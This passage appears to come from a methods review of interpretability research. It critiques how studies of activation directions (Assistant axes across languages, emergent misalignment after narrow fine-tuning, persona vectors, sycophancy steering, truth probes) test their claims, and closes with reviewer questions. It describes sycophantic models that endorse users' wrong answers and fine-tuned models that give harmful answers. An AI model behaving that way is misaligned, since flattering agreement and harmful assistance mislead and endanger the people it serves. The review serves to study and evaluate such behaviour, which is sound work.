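Sampling noise lowers such cosines, so they repeated the extraction in two languages. The cosine between two independent runs was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. As with split-half agreement, the square root of each figure estimates the cosine between a single run's axis and the axis that unlimited answers would give. This is about 0.984 for English and 0.941 for Swahili. Noise therefore multiplies the cosine between the two languages by about 0.984 × 0.941, or 0.93. Correcting for it raises that cosine from 0.378 to only about 0.41, so noise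 explains very little of the difference between the languages.

These figures measure the stability of a contrast vector, not of a principal component. A contrast vector is a difference of averages, which is usually easier to estimate than a direction of maximum variance. The repeated runs may also leave out the uncertainty from choosing 30 particular roles. Yoo and colleagues checked this for English by comparing their axis with the published axis built from all the roles, and found a cosine of 0.964. They couldn't do the same for Swahili because they had no axis built from all the roles.

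They also report that steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis gave 2.1 points more harmful assistance than steering along the English axis, with p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. The test used the same 315 requests in nine languages. For a claim about languages in general, the units are the nine languages, and a two-sided test that flips the signs of nine differences can't give a p-value below 2/512, or about 0.004. Interpreting the reported p-value requires knowing which units the test used.

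### Relating training data to directions

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning has more similar effects on evaluation and training prompts when their activations are similar.

They ran PCA on the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning and measured how much of each evaluation prompt's activation lay in the span of the top components. They then measured how well the components of the training prompts' activation changes reconstructed the evaluation prompt's change. A curve fitted to the two measures gave the following R² values for the last token of the prompt, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and evaluation data.

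| Layer | Number of directions | R² with training components | R² with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 73% | 5% |
| 32 | 128 | 84% | 3% |
| 64 (last) | 16 | 30% | 3% |
| 64 (last) | 128 | 26% | 4% |

The evaluation prompts didn't influence the components, so the scores on those prompts aren't inflated. The control is weak, though, because in a model with 5,120 coordinates, 128 random directions capture about 2.5% of the squared length of almost any prompt's activation vector, and a measure that barely varies between prompts can't predict much. The training components capture far more, and the amount depends on how typical the prompt is, which could explain the relationship. Components from an unrelated set of prompts would be a fairer control. If they predicted the changes equally well, the content of the training data would not explain the relationship.

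In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues used only each question's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. Cross-validated R² was between 0.22 and 0.52. All 12 permutation p-values were 0.00498, the minimum for 200 shuffles, but they rule out only the hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to the scores. Some questions are more likely than others to get harmful answers, and you can probably tell which from their wording. The study compares its predictions with the average score, but a word-count baseline like Zhao's would show whether the activations predict harmlessness better than word counts do.

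In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues looked for training schedules that gave better behaviour while fitting the training data at least as well. For each set of questions, they recorded the largest such advantage between any two runs. On the harmfulness questions, the largest advantage in alignment score was 14.4 points with 24 questions, 9.1 with 50, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with 320. With only 24 questions, selecting the largest difference might have led them to report a schedule whose apparent advantage was mostly noise.

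Other researchers start from a known trait instead of from PCA. Lu and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues that extracted directions, called persona vectors, from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy. These vectors can detect shifts in behaviour caused by fine-tuning, and an analyst can also use them to score training examples. The scores are held out if the examples played no part in building the vector. But finding that the highest-scoring examples look sycophantic is only naming by extremes. A stronger test is to fine-tune separate models on high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen examples, then compare them on new prompts.

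### Naming sycophancy components from tokens

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (August 2026) uses 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)". In the sycophantic prompt, (A) is the wrong answer the user suggested. In the honest prompt, (A) is the answer the model gives when no user states an opinion, and the user suggested a different option.

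The researchers took the differences within pairs, subtracted the mean difference to remove the shift that all the pairs share, and ran PCA on the result. They then measured the share of each activation's squared length in the top components and compared the two groups with a t-test. They tried 16 combinations of layer and number of components in Qwen and Llama, and 28 in Gemma, and kept the combination that separated the groups best. For Qwen, that combination gave t = 21.9 and p < 10⁻⁴⁰.

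The components, the choice of combination and the test all came from the same 200 pairs, so that p-value isn't valid as reported. A valid test would repeatedly swap labels within pairs, rerun the PCA and the whole grid each time, and record the best separation. A t of 22 would probably still be significant. Some of the smaller results are harder to judge. At Gemma's layer 31, for example, the difference is reversed in all four combinations, with p-values between 0.003 and 0.00003.

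Even a valid test would leave a confound. The letter the user suggests matches the letter at the end in every sycophantic prompt and in no honest prompt. The components could therefore be detecting a repeated letter rather than sycophancy, and shuffling these pairs could not rule that out.

The names of the components are also weakly supported because they depend on each component's sign, which is arbitrary. The paper describes the tokens from the positive ends of ten components in each of three models as consistently analytical, but also notes that its steering method gives the same result whichever sign PCA returns. Without a rule for aligning the signs, the positive ends are an arbitrary half of the 60 ends. To test the names, the researchers could mix the token lists from both ends with lists from random directions, then ask people who don't know where each list came from to pick out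 the analytical ones.

The steering results don't depend on these names. The researchers tested steering on three other datasets, and the average rank correlation between steering strength and honesty was 0.92. The method scales activations inside and outside the subspace by different powers of the steering strength, and the best alternative pair of powers reached only 0.48. If the researchers chose their powers after seeing these datasets, 0.92 partly reflects selection. Two later tests with open-ended questions are better evidence because the researchers reused the settings unchanged. The average correlation there was 0.94, although each model answered only 30 questions per test. The lowest of the six correlations was 0.77, which on its own has a one-sided p-value of about 0.05 because each correlation uses only six steering strengths.

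### Which claims met fresh data

| Study | Claim | Tested on fresh data? |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The first component measures similarity to the Assistant | Yes, with one new vector per model; it failed in Llama 3.1 70B |
| Lu and colleagues | Names of the second and third components | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Steering towards the Assistant reduces harmful answers | Yes, on a separate jailbreak dataset |
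| Lu and colleagues | Capping cuts harmful answers by nearly 60% | Partly; the same prompts helped to choose the setting |
| Yoo and colleagues | The axis differs between languages | Yes, with repeated runs in two languages |
| Zhang and colleagues | Activations before fine-tuning predict later scores | Yes, by cross-validation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar prompts change in similar ways | Partly; PCA excluded the evaluation prompts, but the curve was fitted to all of them |
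| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* | The components separate sycophantic from honest prompts | No |
| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* | The components contrast analytical with agreeable language | No |
| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling* | Steering changes honesty steadily | Yes, on five other datasets |

In these studies, claims about behaviour usually faced new data, while claims about what a component means usually didn't.

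Testing on fresh data from the same source may not be enough. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained classifiers to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifiers were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the classifiers from layers 4 to 10 almost always rated false statements above true ones, an error that an ordinary held-out test would have missed.

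No published audit seems to have measured how often findings about directions fail on held-out data. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who report their own failures. Reblitz-Richardson describes six results from one research programme that looked like findings but disappeared when the measuring method was checked. Luo and colleagues list their aborted and superseded experiments, including a claim about causal paths that they withdrew when their reference cases did not reproduce in other models. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, the researchers' original explanation of the model's errors failed their controls, but the behavioural finding held. In each of five random seeds, the model failed on 75% to 93% of sentences about keys and was right on 92% to 96% of other sentences.

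We can't estimate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody counted the findings that were never checked, and researchers who publish their failures are unlikely to be typical. To estimate one, auditors could take a fixed list of published directions, collect new inputs for each, and rerun the original tests without changing the analysis.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. Is the claim about the component as a whole, a coordinate, an input or an outside label?
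2. Did the labels or the tested inputs help to determine the direction, its sign, its layer or its name?
3. If so, did each shuffle repeat every step that used them, or did the test use new data?
4. What are the independent units: tokens, prompts, templates, roles or models?
5. How many components, layers and concepts did the researchers examine, including those they don't report?
6. Does the null distribution resemble real activations, and does a known match pass the test?
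7. How large is the effect, and is the p-value simply the smallest that the number of shuffles allows?
8. Does a new sample of inputs give the same component?
9. Does the result hold for inputs that express the concept in different words or a different format?
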